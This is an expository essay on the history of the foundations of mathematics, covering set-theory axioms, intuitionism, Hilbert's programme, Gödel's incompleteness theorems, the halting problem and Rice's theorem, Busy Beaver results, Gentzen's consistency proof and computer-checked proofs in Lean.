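1. **Extensionality:** sets with the same members are the same set.
2. **Elementary sets:** there is a set with no members, and for any objects *a* and *b* there are sets {*a*} and {*a*, *b*}.
3. **Separation:** given a set, those of its members that satisfy a definite property form a set.
4. **Power set:** the subsets of a set form a set.
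5. **Union:** the members of the members of a set form a set.
6. **Choice:** for any set of non-empty sets that do not overlap, there is a set containing exactly one member of each.
7. **Infinity:** there is an infinite set.

Separation replaces Frege's rule and lets a condition only pick out a subset of a set we already have. To repeat Russell's argument inside a set *M*, let *M*₀ be the set of members of *M* that are not members of themselves. *M*₀ cannot be a member of itself, because none of its members is. If *M*₀ were a member of *M*, it would then meet the condition and so belong to itself, which is a contradiction. So *M*₀ is not in *M*. Russell's argument now proves a harmless theorem, that every set leaves something out, and so there is no set of all sets.

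Zermelo admitted that he could not prove his axioms consistent and could only point out that they removed each known paradox. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré remarked that Zermelo had built a wall to keep intruders out without checking whether any were already inside. The axioms were also vague about what makes a property "definite". Hermann Weyl in 1910 and Thoralf Skolem in 1922 fixed this by allowing only properties that a logical formula can express using "is a member of" and "equals".

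Later mathematicians added two more axioms. Under Replacement, if a rule assigns an object to each member of a set, those objects also form a set. Foundation rules out oddities such as sets that contain themselves. The resulting system, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is the standard one today and is called ZFC, or ZF when choice is left out.

### Brouwer and the excluded middle

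The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer thought the real trouble lay in the logic, which new axioms did not address. He held that mathematics consists of mental constructions, and that asserting a statement requires having a construction that proves it. Under the law of the excluded middle, every statement is either true or false, but Brouwer held that nobody may assert "*P* or not *P*" without a method for establishing one of the two. He called his position intuitionism.

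*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) gives the example that we cannot say in general that a real number either equals zero or does not. To see why, we can define a number *x* from 0 to 1 whose *n*th decimal digit is 0 if 2*n* + 2 is the sum of two primes, and 1 if it is not. We can compute as many digits as we like, but *x* equals zero only if every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, which nobody in Brouwer's day could prove or refute.

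A short proof that Brouwer would refuse concerns irrational numbers, those that are not fractions. It claims that there are irrational numbers *a* and *b* for which *a^b* is rational:

1. The number √2^√2 is either rational or irrational.
2. If it is rational, take *a* = *b* = √2.
3. If it is irrational, take *a* = √2^√2 and *b* = √2. Then *a^b* = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2.

Step 1 uses the law of excluded middle, so the proof does not show which pair works. Brouwer could accept a different proof of the same claim, which uses *a* = √2 and *b* = 2 log₂ 3, so that *a^b* = 3. Here *b* is irrational because no power of 2 except 1 is also a power of 3. He could also accept the usual proof that √2 is not a fraction, since deriving a contradiction from an assumption is a valid way to refute it.

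According to van Dalen's *Progress, Recognition, and Frictions*, Brouwer was cautious in print at first. The tone changed when Weyl, a former student of David Hilbert, adopted intuitionism and announced a new crisis in the foundations of mathematics. Hilbert, the most influential mathematician in Germany, replied to both men in unmistakable terms.

### Hilbert's programme

Hilbert wanted to keep all of Cantor's mathematics and justify it by methods that Brouwer would have to accept. He proposed that mathematicians first replace their ordinary proofs with formal ones, each a finite string of symbols, and then show, by reasoning only about such strings, that no formal proof ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. This second step is like showing that a certain position can never arise in a game of chess. It does not require believing in infinite sets, even when the strings are meant to describe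 them.

A consistency proof would also have given sceptics a practical guarantee. Suppose a proof in an axiom system for infinite sets shows that no whole numbers satisfy a certain equation, and someone then finds numbers that do. Checking those numbers is a finite calculation, which the system can reproduce as a proof that the equation has a solution, so the system would contradict itself. If the system is consistent, then, no such numbers exist, even if one doubts the infinite sets used in the proof.

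In 1928 Hilbert described mathematics as "a presuppositionless science" and claimed that the consistency of arithmetic was already established. *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (2026), an article from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, suggests that he probably expected his programme to succeed completely. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 ruled out the kind of consistency proof he wanted.

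### How choice won acceptance

Meanwhile, mathematicians kept using the axiom of choice. Ernst Steinitz relied on it in 1910 for his general theory of fields, the number systems of algebra, and in 1918 Wacław Sierpiński showed that many theorems of analysis depended on it.

In 1924, Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice to prove that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces that can be moved and rotated to form two solid balls, each the same size as the first. The result seems contradictory because moving a piece doesn't change its volume, but the proof relies on pieces too irregular to have a volume. Mathematicians could reasonably have taken this as a refutation of the axiom. Most instead gave up the belief that every set of points has a volume, much as Weierstrass's function had made them give up the belief that continuous curves have slopes.

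Opinion on the axiom of choice remained divided for some time. Eric Schechter, a mathematician at Vanderbilt University, says that Tarski submitted a paper to the journal of the French Academy showing that another statement about infinite sets implies the axiom. Maurice Fréchet rejected it on the grounds that an implication between two well-known truths was not new, while Lebesgue rejected it on the grounds that an implication between two falsehoods was of no interest.

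In 1938 Gödel removed the main worry about the axiom of choice by showing that adding it to ZF cannot create a contradiction unless ZF already has one. He considered only the sets that can be built in stages, where each new set is defined by a formula from those already built. These sets satisfy all the axioms of ZF. They also satisfy choice, because ordering the formulas puts the sets in order too, and a choice function can then take the first member of each set. Any derivation of a contradiction from ZF with choice could therefore be applied to these sets to give a contradiction in ZF alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this put the question of the axiom's soundness to rest. That is a little strong, since Gödel showed only that choice adds no risk to that of the other axioms, but working mathematicians were mainly concerned with that added risk.

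Paul Cohen proved the other half in 1963. He showed that, if ZF is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the statement that some infinite list of pairs of sets of real numbers has no choice function. The axiom of choice therefore cannot be proved from the other axioms. This confirmed the comparison with the axiom of parallels that Zermelo had made 55 years earlier.

### Brouwer's removal from the Annalen

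Argument alone decided some of these questions. Russell's letter showed that Frege's rule led to a contradiction, so no one could keep it, whatever they thought about infinity. Gödel's and Cohen's proofs settled what ZF implies about the axiom of choice. But no theorem obliged anyone to accept that axiom or the law of excluded middle. Edwards judges that most mathematicians reject intuitionism mainly on pragmatic grounds, because it would forbid too much and make the rest of mathematics too fussy.

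Institutional power also played a part. Hilbert and Brouwer both sat on the board of *Mathematische Annalen*, Germany's leading mathematics journal. On 27 October 1928 Brouwer received a telegram that opened a campaign to remove him, and Hilbert got his way. Van Dalen holds in *The War of the Frogs and the Mice* that the affair led indirectly to the end of the dispute over foundations. Albert Einstein, then one of the journal's four principal editors, wrote in a letter printed in the Einstein Papers that "less painful means" might have been enough to counter Brouwer's excessive influence.

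*Ce périodique foncièrement international* (van Dalen and Remmert, 2007) gives at least three causes for the affair, including the quarrel over foundations and the politics left over from the First World War. IMA mentions accusations of nationalist "blackmail" after Hilbert's opponents tried to organize a boycott of the 1928 international congress in Bologna. *Brouwer and Hausdorff on Reassessing the Foundations Crisis* treats the intellectual issues as marginal and the affair as a struggle for control of the journal.

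Power probably explains the silence after 1928 better than it explains the outcome. Years before the telegram, Steinitz and Sierpiński had shown what choice could do, and a generation was already learning set theory from Felix Hausdorff's 1914 textbook. The French critics of choice kept their positions, and Lebesgue was able to reject Tarski's paper. Still, the timing was unfortunate, because IMA reports that the affair ended Brouwer's public career. The profession therefore lost its most forceful critic three years before Gödel showed that Hilbert's answer to him could not succeed as planned.

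### What dissenters could still do

Someone who doubted the axiom of choice could ask colleagues to mark where they used it. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Early Development of Set Theory* (2007) records that in the 1920s and 1930s mathematicians marked these uses as a matter of ritual, and stopped only after Gödel's result. They could do this without agreeing on whether the axiom was true, because once Zermelo had stated it, everyone could recognize a use of it. People writing AI safety cases could similarly mark each place where they rely on a disputed assumption, such as that a new model resembles earlier ones.

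Mathematicians who doubted the axiom of choice could also use weaker forms of it. Countable choice allows arbitrary selections from a sequence of sets, and dependent choice allows each selection to depend on the one before. These are enough for much of analysis, but not for Banach and Tarski's construction of two balls from one. Any statement purely about whole numbers that has a proof in ZFC also has one in ZF, which omits choice, because Gödel's constructible sets include the same whole numbers as the full universe of sets.

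Intuitionists had a harder time, because nearly all of ordinary mathematics uses the excluded middle. They could search for direct proofs, as with *a* = √2 and *b* = 2 log₂ 3, and sometimes they learned more from the direct proof. For instance, Dedekind studied factorization in number systems using infinite sets called ideals, but his definition gave no way to test whether a number belongs to a given ideal. Kronecker's theory of factorization included a procedure for doing so.

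## What logic showed cannot be proved or decided, 1931–1953

Hilbert wanted a proof, by methods that even Brouwer would accept, that formalised mathematics never leads to a contradiction. In September 1930 Kurt Gödel, a 24-year-old logician from Vienna, announced a theorem at a conference in Königsberg that put this hope in doubt, and he soon proved a second that all but ended it. Alan Turing in 1936 and Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 then proved that no general method can answer certain questions about computer programs. People now cite these theorems in arguments about AI, and whether those arguments hold depends heavily on exactly what the theorems state.

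### Gödel's first theorem

A formal system consists of a precise language, axioms and rules of inference, and an algorithm can check whether any given sequence of formulas is a proof in it. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* puts the result roughly like this:

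> Any consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete.

The amount is small. Seven axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication are enough.

To prove the theorem for a system *F*, Gödel first turned formulas into numbers. If the symbol "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, we can code the formula 0 = 0 as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, so we can recover the formula from 90. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it can be coded as a number too. Since checking a proof is mechanical, "*x* is the code of a proof of the formula with code *y*" becomes a relation between numbers, like "*x* is divisible by *y*" but much longer to write out. For any two particular numbers, *F* can prove that the relation holds or prove that it doesn't.

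Gödel then built a sentence that refers to its own code:

1. Let *A*(*x*) be the formula "*F* has no proof of the formula we get by taking the formula with code *x* and putting the number *x* in place of its variable".
2. *A*(*x*) has a code of its own. Call it *a*.
3. Let *G* be the sentence *A*(*a*).
4. *G* is then true exactly if *F* has no proof of the formula we get by putting *a* in place of the variable in *A*. But that formula is *G*.

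An English sentence in the style of the philosopher W. V. Quine works the same way: "has no proof when preceded by its own quotation" has no proof when preceded by its own quotation. *F* proves only that *G* and "*F* has no proof of *G*" are equivalent, which is all the argument needs. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises some caution about the common description of *G* as asserting its own unprovability.

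Suppose *F* proves *G*. Then some number codes that proof, and *F* can prove this by calculation, so *F* also proves that *G* has a proof. That amounts to proving the negation of *G*, so *F* is inconsistent. Therefore, if *F* is consistent, it has no proof of *G*, which is exactly the condition for *G* to be true.

Suppose instead that *F* is consistent and proves the negation of *G*. Then *F* proves that some number is the code of a proof of *G*, but also proves of each particular number, 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it is not. This is strange but not a contradiction, so Gödel had to assume that *F* never does it. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence, roughly equivalent to "for any proof of this sentence, there is a proof of its negation with a smaller code".

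A truth that *F* cannot prove can still be proved in another system, though people often conclude that it has no proof at all. If we add *G* to *F* as an axiom, the new system proves *G* in one line. The new system has an unprovable sentence of its own, and so does every later system built this way. The limit is more serious for a system as strong as ZFC, because a proof of its *G* would have to use principles that mathematicians have not yet agreed to accept.

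Theories that do not meet these conditions can be complete. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that whole-number arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete. Tarski proved the same for the arithmetic of the real numbers with both operations, and for Euclidean geometry. Each of these theories also has a decision procedure, an algorithm that correctly answers every question of a given kind.

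### Gödel's second theorem

*F* can also express its own consistency as the statement Con(*F*), "no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1".

1. The argument above showed that if *F* is consistent, then *F* has no proof of *G*.
2. That argument uses only elementary reasoning about codes, so *F* can carry it out. *F* therefore proves "if Con(*F*), then *G*".
3. If *F* also proved Con(*F*), it would prove *G*.
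4. A consistent *F* does not prove *G*, so it does not prove Con(*F*).

Step 2 requires slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem does. The usual minimum is primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a restricted system for elementary calculation that does not refer to infinite sets.

Kennedy (2025), in *Supplement to Kurt Gödel*, reports a shorter argument for set theory, which the philosopher Saul Kripke credits to Kazimierz Kuratowski. Suppose set theory could prove that the sets built up to some stage satisfy all its axioms. Those sets would then satisfy this theorem too, so they would include an earlier stage that also satisfies the axioms, that stage would include a still earlier one, and so on forever. This is impossible because any descending sequence of stages must end. The argument rules out only this strong form of consistency proof, whereas Gödel's theorem covers the weaker statement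 Con(*F*).

A proof of Con(*F*) within *F* would not have reassured anyone, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. Chow (2018) points out in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that someone who doubts a system has no reason to trust its proof of its own consistency. The theorem still damaged Hilbert's plan, because a system that cannot prove its own consistency with all its methods cannot do so with only the few that Brouwer would accept.

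### Turing and the halting problem

Hilbert also wanted a decision procedure for logic, which would determine whether a given statement follows from given axioms. Proving that no such procedure exists required a definition of "procedure".

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, imagined a machine with a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads one symbol, and it may replace that symbol, move one square left or right, and change state. Turing claimed that such machines can compute anything a person can compute by following rules on paper. He admitted that arguments for this claim were bound to be "appeals to intuition", and he offered three kinds: direct appeals to intuition, many examples, and a proof that a second definition, based on what follows from axioms in formal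 logic, gives the same computable numbers. In an appendix he outlined a proof that his definition was equivalent to a very different one by Alonzo Church. Mathematicians accept Turing's claim on this kind of evidence, although they require proof for the theorems built on it.

The best-known theorem concerns halting. Suppose we have a checker that takes any program *p* and any input *x*, always gives an answer, and always correctly reports whether *p* eventually stops on *x*. We could use it to write a program *Q*, which takes a program *p* as its input:

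1. Ask the checker whether *p* stops when its input is its own text.
2. If the checker answers "halts", loop forever.
3. If the checker answers "runs forever", stop.

When *Q* runs on its own text, it loops forever if the checker's output is "halts", and it halts if the output is "runs forever". Either output is wrong, so no such checker exists. This is Cantor's diagonal argument again, with programs as rows and inputs as columns. The halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm solves it correctly in every case.

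Textbooks usually credit Turing with proving the halting problem undecidable, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" doesn't appear in his paper. His machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar proof in a 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Turing did prove that no machine can decide whether a given machine will ever print a particular symbol, which is nearly the same problem, so Hamkins and Nenu think he deserves qualified credit.

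Turing's own proof was about a machine that prints digits forever. He worried that a bare contradiction would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he showed where the machine gets stuck:

1. Suppose a checker can tell which machines print infinitely many digits.
2. Build a machine *H* that goes through all machines in order, uses the checker to pick out those that do, and copies the first digit of the first such machine, the second digit of the second, and so on.
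3. *H* never runs out of digits to copy, so the checker must approve *H* itself.
4. When *H* reaches its own description, it has to copy a digit from its own output, and that digit is the one it's trying to work out. It never finishes.

The decision procedure Hilbert sought for logic is also impossible. If a program halts, Peano arithmetic can prove it, because someone can write out the whole run and check each step. If the program doesn't halt, Peano arithmetic can't prove that it does, because its axioms are true of the whole numbers and so prove only true statements. A procedure for deciding what follows from axioms would therefore decide whether any program halts, which no procedure can do.

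Incompleteness also follows from the undecidability of halting. Suppose a formal system proves only true statements about halting and, for every program and input, proves either "halts" or "runs forever". We could then decide halting by listing the system's proofs until one of those two statements appears. Since no algorithm can decide halting for every program and input, any formal system that proves only true statements about halting must leave some cases unproved. In those cases the program runs forever, because a program that halts leaves a finite record that can be checked.

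### Rice's theorem

Rice extended the result from halting to almost any question about what a program does. Suppose someone offers a checker that correctly reports, for every program, whether it ever prints the user's password. To find out whether some other program *p* halts on input *x*, we write a new program:

1. Run *p* on *x*, and hide anything it prints.
2. If *p* stops, print the user's password.

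The new program prints the password if and only if *p* halts on *x*. The password checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

Rice's theorem covers any property of behaviour, meaning one that depends only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. The property also has to be non-trivial, which means that some programs have it and others don't. No algorithm decides such a property for every program. The proof uses the same trick:

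1. Let *L* be a program that loops forever on every input. If *L* has the property, switch to the opposite property, since a checker for one is also a checker for the other. We can therefore assume that *L* lacks it.
2. Let *M* be a program that has the property.
3. Given any *p* and *x*, write a program *N* that takes an input *y*, first runs *p* on *x*, and then, if *p* stops, runs *M* on *y*.
4. If *p* halts on *x*, *N* gives the same outputs as *M*, so it has the property. If not, *N* never outputs anything, just like *L*, so it lacks the property.
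5. A checker for the property, applied to *N*, would therefore reveal whether *p* halts on *x*.

The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text or running time. We can decide whether a program has fewer than 1,000 lines by counting them, and whether it stops on a given input within 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps.

### Settling programs one at a time

Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out one method that works for every program. They don't imply that any particular program is beyond proof. For example, this one finds the remainder when *a* is divided by *b*:

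> Take whole numbers *a* ≥ 0 and *b* ≥ 1.
> Set *r* = *a*.
> While *r* ≥ *b*, replace *r* with *r* − *b*.
> Output *r*.

We can prove that it always stops and that its output always lies between 0 and *b* − 1:

1. Each pass through the loop lowers *r* by at least 1, because *b* is at least 1.
2. The program subtracts *b* only when *r* ≥ *b*, so *r* never falls below 0.
3. A whole number can't keep falling without going below 0, so the loop ends.
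4. The loop ends only when *r* < *b*, so the output is between 0 and *b* − 1.

This covers infinitely many inputs. It also relies on *b* ≥ 1, because if *b* is 0, subtracting it changes nothing and the program runs forever.

Mathematicians have done the same for far harder programs. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled whether each Turing machine with five states and two symbols halts when it starts on a blank tape. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant variants, 181,385,789 machines remained. General methods settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 runs for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters a repeating loop. The slowest machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum.

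Any five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps will never stop, so running a machine for that many steps is a procedure for deciding whether it halts. Turing had foreseen this kind of progress. He suggested that people might work out any number of digits of a sequence that no machine computes, "but not by a uniform process", and that they would keep needing new methods.

For larger machines, deciding whether they halt can be as hard as any problem in mathematics. Blanchard and colleagues mention a machine with 744 states that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, is false. Nobody knew whether it halts until November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis, as MoveTheNeedle.news describes in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof means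 that the machine runs forever.

A machine with four more states searches the theorems of ZF for a contradiction and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove that it never halts. In a September post, theHigherGeometer (2026) gives 549 states as the size of the smallest known machine whose halting ZFC cannot settle, and Blanchard and colleagues mention a 432-state machine for ZF that is still awaiting verification. Anyone who trusts set theory enough to use it has good reason to believe that these machines run forever, but cannot prove it from the axioms of that theory.

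### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

A sound checker never approves a program that lacks the property in question, though it may fail to approve one that has it. The theorems do not rule out such a checker. Suppose our halting checker may also answer "don't know", and we change *Q* so that it stops when it gets that answer. If we run *Q* on its own text, "halts" and "runs forever" are both still wrong answers, but "don't know" is not, so there is no contradiction.

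The theorem still implies that a checker that always returns an answer, and never a wrong one, must return "don't know" for some programs, including its own *Q*. We can work out that *Q* stops, because the checker returns "don't know" for it. We could add this case to the checker, but the improved checker would have a new *Q*, just as a system that gains *G* as an axiom has a new unprovable sentence.

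The general methods of Blanchard and colleagues give one of three answers: HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Most prove that a machine never halts by finding a set of situations that includes the starting one, includes none in which the machine halts, and has no step leading out of it. For example, a program might start with *n* = 1, keep adding 2, and stop if *n* reaches 100. It never stops, because 1 is odd, adding 2 to an odd number gives another odd number, and 100 is even.

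If the program instead stops when *n* = −1, it also runs forever. But −1 is odd, so a checker that tracks only whether numbers are odd or even has to return "don't know". A better checker would detect that *n* is always positive.

A checker that returns "don't know" for every program is also sound, so a useful checker must also approve enough of the programs people need. Rice's theorem is about all possible programs, but a programmer needs only one that does the job. When the checker returns "don't know", the programmer can simplify the program until the checker approves it.

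### What changes when memory is finite

Turing's machines have unlimited tape, but real computers have finite memory. Suppose a computer has *m* bits of memory, counting everything that affects its next step, and receives no input while it runs. It has at most 2*ᵐ* possible states, and each state determines the next. If it is still running after 2*ᵐ* steps, it must have been in some state twice, so it will loop forever. We can therefore decide whether it halts by running it for 2*ᵐ* steps.

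Hamkins and Nenu note that repeating loops are easy to detect even with unlimited tape, since we can recognise a repetition when it happens. The difficulty comes from programs that run forever without repeating, which is impossible with finite memory. Halting is therefore decidable when memory is finite, and so are other properties of behaviour, because a checker can follow every possible input through every possible state.

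Finite memory makes the problem decidable in principle, but in practice this helps only with small systems. For 20 bits of memory, the limit is about a million steps. For 300 bits, which hold fewer than 40 letters of text, it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Sound checkers help here too, because a description such as "*n* is odd" covers a huge number of states at once.

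### Which part of Hilbert's programme failed

John von Neumann, who had worked on Hilbert's programme, was in the audience at Königsberg. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program*, he soon wrote to Gödel that he had derived the second theorem from the first, but Gödel had already found it. Von Neumann then showed that a consistency proof by Wilhelm Ackermann, on which Hilbert had partly based his confident 1928 claim, was flawed.

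Hilbert's first step, replacing ordinary proofs with formal ones, succeeded. Systems such as ZFC can express ordinary mathematics. His search for a decision procedure failed, and so did his plan to prove consistency by "finitary" reasoning, his term for methods that deal only with finite strings of symbols.

The case against a finitary proof of Peano arithmetic's consistency assumes that Peano arithmetic can reproduce every finitary argument. If it can, such a proof would become a proof inside Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The assumption is not itself a theorem, because Hilbert never defined "finitary" exactly. In 1931 Gödel left open the possibility that some finitary methods went beyond Peano arithmetic, and so did Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays. Since about 1934 nearly everyone has accepted that the methods Hilbert's school had in mind do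 not.

The philosopher Michael Detlefsen, one of the exceptions, argues that other formulas express consistency just as well as Con(*F*) does, and that *F* can prove some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy convincingly replies that these formulas depend on unusual notions of proof that Hilbert would probably have rejected.

People close to the programme drew different conclusions from its failure. *In the Shadow of Incompleteness* recounts that von Neumann and the French logician Jacques Herbrand thought Gödel had undermined it, while Gödel and Bernays thought formal proofs could still be studied productively. Gerhard Gentzen soon showed how productive that study could be.

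### Gentzen's proof and its price

In 1936 Gentzen published a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, he had to use at least one principle that Peano arithmetic can't prove. He used one about an ordering of finite objects.

Gentzen's ordering is easier to understand through a simpler one, in which pairs of whole numbers are arranged like words in a dictionary, so that (1, 1,000,000) comes before (2, 0). If we start at (2, 0) and keep moving to smaller pairs, we have to lower the first number, after which the second can be as large as we like. But we can lower the first number at most twice, and while it stays the same the second can only fall, so we must eventually stop. Gentzen's ordering nests this idea to every finite depth. Its length is the infinite ordinal ε₀, but Chow describes its members as finite lists of finite lists, which don't require belief in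 infinite sets.

Chow explains Gentzen's proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent as a game. The player starts with some statements on a board and tries to reach a true numerical equation such as 2 + 2 = 4. The player chooses the number when a statement begins "there is a number", and an opponent chooses it when a statement begins "for every number". Gentzen showed how to turn any proof in Peano arithmetic into a winning strategy for the statement it proves. The statement 0 = 1 is false and offers no moves, so it has no winning strategy and Peano arithmetic can't prove it. Gentzen used the ordering to show that the game always ends.

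All of this works in PRA except the principle that no program can produce an endless sequence of ever smaller members of the ordering. Peano arithmetic proves the principle for each fixed depth of nesting, but not for all depths at once. Gentzen had therefore reduced the consistency of arithmetic, which includes complicated statements about infinitely many numbers, to a single claim about finite lists.

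Gentzen thought the principle indisputable, but others were less sure. Bourbaki, the French group that wrote an influential series of textbooks, held that the proof gave less certainty than Hilbert had wanted. In a passage that *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021) quotes, the group called the degree of certainty "essentially a matter of personal psychology". In 2010 Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, said in a lecture that the proof had not convinced him and that he seriously suspected someone might find a contradiction in arithmetic. Chow answers that Gentzen's principle has a normal inductive proof, and that mathematicians accept much stronger inductions elsewhere.

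### Why mathematicians kept their axioms

Gödel found no contradiction, and his theorems invalidated no accepted proof. By the usual standard, the consistency of arithmetic was already settled. ZFC proves it easily, because the set of whole numbers satisfies the Peano axioms and no object can both have a property and lack it. This proof won't persuade someone who doubts infinite sets, but Chow observes that every consistency proof assumes something and that a sceptic can always ask for a proof of that assumption.

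To be consistent, someone who rejects Gentzen's proof because it isn't constructive enough should also give up the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, a basic result of calculus stating that every bounded infinite sequence of real numbers has a subsequence that converges. Most mathematicians would rather trust the axioms than give up this theorem.

Later work also showed that mathematicians had less to lose from a contradiction than it seemed. Sieg (1998) reports in *Proof theory* that they can develop most of classical analysis in systems that prove nothing about whole numbers beyond what Peano arithmetic proves. If someone found a contradiction in ZFC, mathematicians could still develop most of calculus in a weaker system.

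Logicians stopped looking for an absolute guarantee of consistency and began to ask what each system depends on. In 1938, for example, Gödel proved that if the other axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain consistent when the axiom of choice is added. Other logicians worked out which axioms a given theorem needs.

None of this made it easier for any theorem to gain acceptance, even with overwhelming evidence. One six-state Turing machine, nicknamed Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly replaces an even *x* with 3*x*/2 and an odd *x* with (3*x* − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, …. It halts only if odd numbers ever come up more than twice as often as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of that at less than 1 in 10^224,000,000, but mathematicians still regard the question as open. On 30 October 2026 the online collaboration bbchallenge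 counted 608 six-state machines for which nobody had settled whether they halt. The collaboration has good reason to insist on proof, because similar estimates have given a 100% chance of halting for machines that provably never halt.

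## Proofs that only computers can check, 1976–2026

Since 1976 mathematicians have had to decide whether an argument is still a proof when no person can read it through. At first computers only did calculations that were too long for people, but later they checked whole proofs, and by 2026 they were writing them as well. In November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared as 17 million lines of code with no written explanation. The people who check such code certified it within about a day, but mathematicians and philosophers still disagree about whether a correct proof that nobody understands is enough.

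### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976, using a strategy that was already about a century old. The easiest case shows how it works:

1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible.
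2. Suppose that one of its regions has three neighbours or fewer. Shrink that region until it disappears. The map now has fewer regions, so four colours are enough for it.
3. Put the region back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, so we can give it the fourth.
4. The map therefore needs only four colours, which contradicts step 1. So a smallest counterexample has no such region.

Every flat map has a region with five neighbours or fewer, and the cases left to prove were four and five neighbours. Alfred Kempe published an argument for both in 1879. Eleven years later, Percy Heawood found that the argument for five neighbours was wrong. Appel and Haken replaced that case with nearly 2,000 larger arrangements of regions. They showed, largely by hand, that a smallest counterexample must contain at least one of these arrangements, and a computer showed that it can't contain any. Nobody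 could have done the computer's part on paper, because some of the arrangements are surrounded by a ring of 14 regions, which has 199,291 colourings even when those that differ only by swapping colours are counted as one.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician had surveyed the whole proof of the four-color theorem. He argued that the theorem was an experimental result because people believed it partly on the basis of a computer's output. Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable isn't part of what makes something a proof. Teller was probably right about the definition, but Tymoczko could still ask why anyone should believe the output.

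Mathematicians answered that question gradually. According to Klowden and Tao, they came to expect authors to provide code that others can run again, a clear separation between the calculations and the rest of the argument, and extra data for checking that the calculations make sense. Klowden and Tao think this moved mathematics towards the natural sciences, where a well-designed and well-reported experiment also counts as evidence. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler computer proof with 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof.

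### The Kepler conjecture and its referees

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which has a density of π/√18, or about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that he had completed with the help of a student, Samuel Ferguson. The proof had several hundred pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data, and it relied on a computer to solve roughly 100,000 optimisation problems.

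The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After four years their chairman, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would never be able to certify it. The journal published the proof in 2005 anyway.

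In most fields, 99% certainty would have settled the question, but Hales organised a project to write a formal proof, which finished in 2014. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the project took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines.

### Scholze's request

Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had a similar worry about a proof that used no computer. In December 2020 he publicly asked for a formal check of a theorem about "liquid" vector spaces that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, which they needed to apply algebraic methods to parts of analysis. Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem, but he had struggled with the proof for much of 2019 and suspected that nobody else had dared to look at the details.

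Volunteers led by Johan Commelin took up the request in Lean. They checked the part that worried Scholze most within about six months and finished the whole theorem in July 2022, confirming that the proof was correct. They also found a simpler substitute for one of its main ingredients, and Scholze said he now better understood why the argument works. Formalisation produced understanding as well as certainty here, no doubt because people had to work through every step themselves.

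### How a proof assistant works

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013. Its mathematical library, Mathlib, now contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, by Hales's count. Someone who proves a new theorem can cite any of these instead of proving it again. In Lean, the earlier theorem that two even numbers have an even sum looks like this:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
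    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first two lines state the theorem. The next two name the halves of *m* and *n*. The last gives *a* + *b* as the required *c* and uses the distributive law.

Lean expands such a script into a complete formal proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks every step. The kernel should reject any invalid step, even if the rest of Lean contains mistakes or the script comes from a careless person or an AI model. A reader who trusts the kernel can therefore skip the proof and read only the first two lines.

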